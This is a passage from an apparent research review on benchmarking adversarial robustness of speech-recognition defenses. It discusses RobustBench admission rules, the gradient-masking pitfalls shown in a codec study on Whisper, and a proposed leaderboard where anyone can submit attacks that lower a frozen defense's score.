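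RobustBench generally accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and do not run their own optimization on each input. AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of a model that breaks one of these rules, for much the same reasons that earlier evaluations overestimated defenses that obfuscate gradients. The AutoAttack software warns users when it detects signs of randomness or missing gradients. Researchers have to study the excluded defenses separately, as *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) does for those that adjust themselves to each input.

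The same rules would exclude most of the speech defenses in the first table. Sequential smoothing adds random noise, neural codecs and WaveGuard's quantization have no useful gradient, and the Sobolev defense runs a search on every recording. Temporal dependency and PVP would also be excluded because they are detectors, and the main RobustBench rankings don't allow a defense to reject an input. Dompteur might qualify, as would adversarially trained recognizers. A speech leaderboard with these rules would be trustworthy but would cover only a small group of defenses.

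### Would a standard suite become the next fixed attack?

A standard test suite for speech would raise the minimum level of testing. Some published defenses have been tested only against a single-step attack or against adversarial recordings made to fool the recognizer without the defense. A suite with iterative attacks, several target phrases and multiple random draws would expose many of the weak defenses before publication. It would also let operators compare defenses using results from the same recordings.

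Researchers may keep adjusting a defense until it withstands every attack in the suite, and the suite would then work much like a fixed attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists eight of the field's unchecked assumptions. It ranks as most consequential the assumption that a defense is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks. It argues that if this assumption is false, every leaderboard ranking holds only until someone invents a new attack.

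The codec study shows how this could happen. Suppose a speech benchmark had adopted the study's weaker adaptive attack, BPDA with the identity function, as its standard. At a limit of 0.005, Whisper's WER under this attack was 59% with MP3, 22% with Opus and 7% with each of the three neural codecs. The neural codecs would have ranked first, largely because the attack could not optimize through them. That ranking would have given developers a reason to build more defenses that block gradients.

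Tramèr and colleagues read each defense paper for reasons why the defense might fail, then wrote an attack based on those reasons. A suite of attacks chosen in advance cannot do this. It still seems worth having as a first test, because a defense that fails it needs no further study. Any defense that passes must then be tested with a serious attack designed for it.

### Accepting new attacks on old defenses

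A better benchmark would let anyone lower a defense's score at any time by submitting a successful attack. Developers would submit a working copy of the defense with its thresholds fixed, and the organizers would freeze it so that nobody could later block particular recordings. Attackers would submit altered versions of the public test recordings. The organizers would check that each perturbation is within the limit, run the frozen defense on the altered recording, and record whether the attack succeeded. They wouldn't need to know how the attacker found the perturbation, so a new stand-in gradient, a black-box search and a lucky guess would count equally.

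For a defense d tested on n recordings, let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if the defense holds on recording i against submission a, and 0 if it fails. The score is

$$\hat R_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A_d} s_{i,a}$$

where $A_d$ contains every submission so far. The set only grows, so the score can only fall. The organizers could calculate separate scores for each perturbation limit and for targeted and untargeted attacks.

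Random defenses need more careful testing, because an attacker who submits enough recordings will eventually succeed by chance. The organizers could run each submission 100 times with fresh randomness and count it only if it succeeds in, say, at least half the runs. This is practical for fast systems. PVP takes 0.08 seconds per recording, so 100 runs on each of 500 recordings would take a little over an hour. Detectors would also need to be tested on a large set of ordinary speech, so that a defense couldn't score well by rejecting everything.

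The attacks that bypassed the temporal dependency detector are scattered across separate papers, so the detector still looked respectable when Pizarro and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2026. A shared record would have listed the attack that always got past it next to its scores against fixed attacks.

The main weakness of this design is that attackers choose their targets. A famous defense will attract many attempts and an obscure one perhaps none, so the obscure one may keep the higher score. The benchmark should therefore leave a defense unranked until someone other than its developers has attacked it, and show how many people have tried. Automated agents could give every defense the same minimum amount of testing for a few dollars per defense. Someone also has to keep old defenses running as software changes, for longer than a single research grant lasts.
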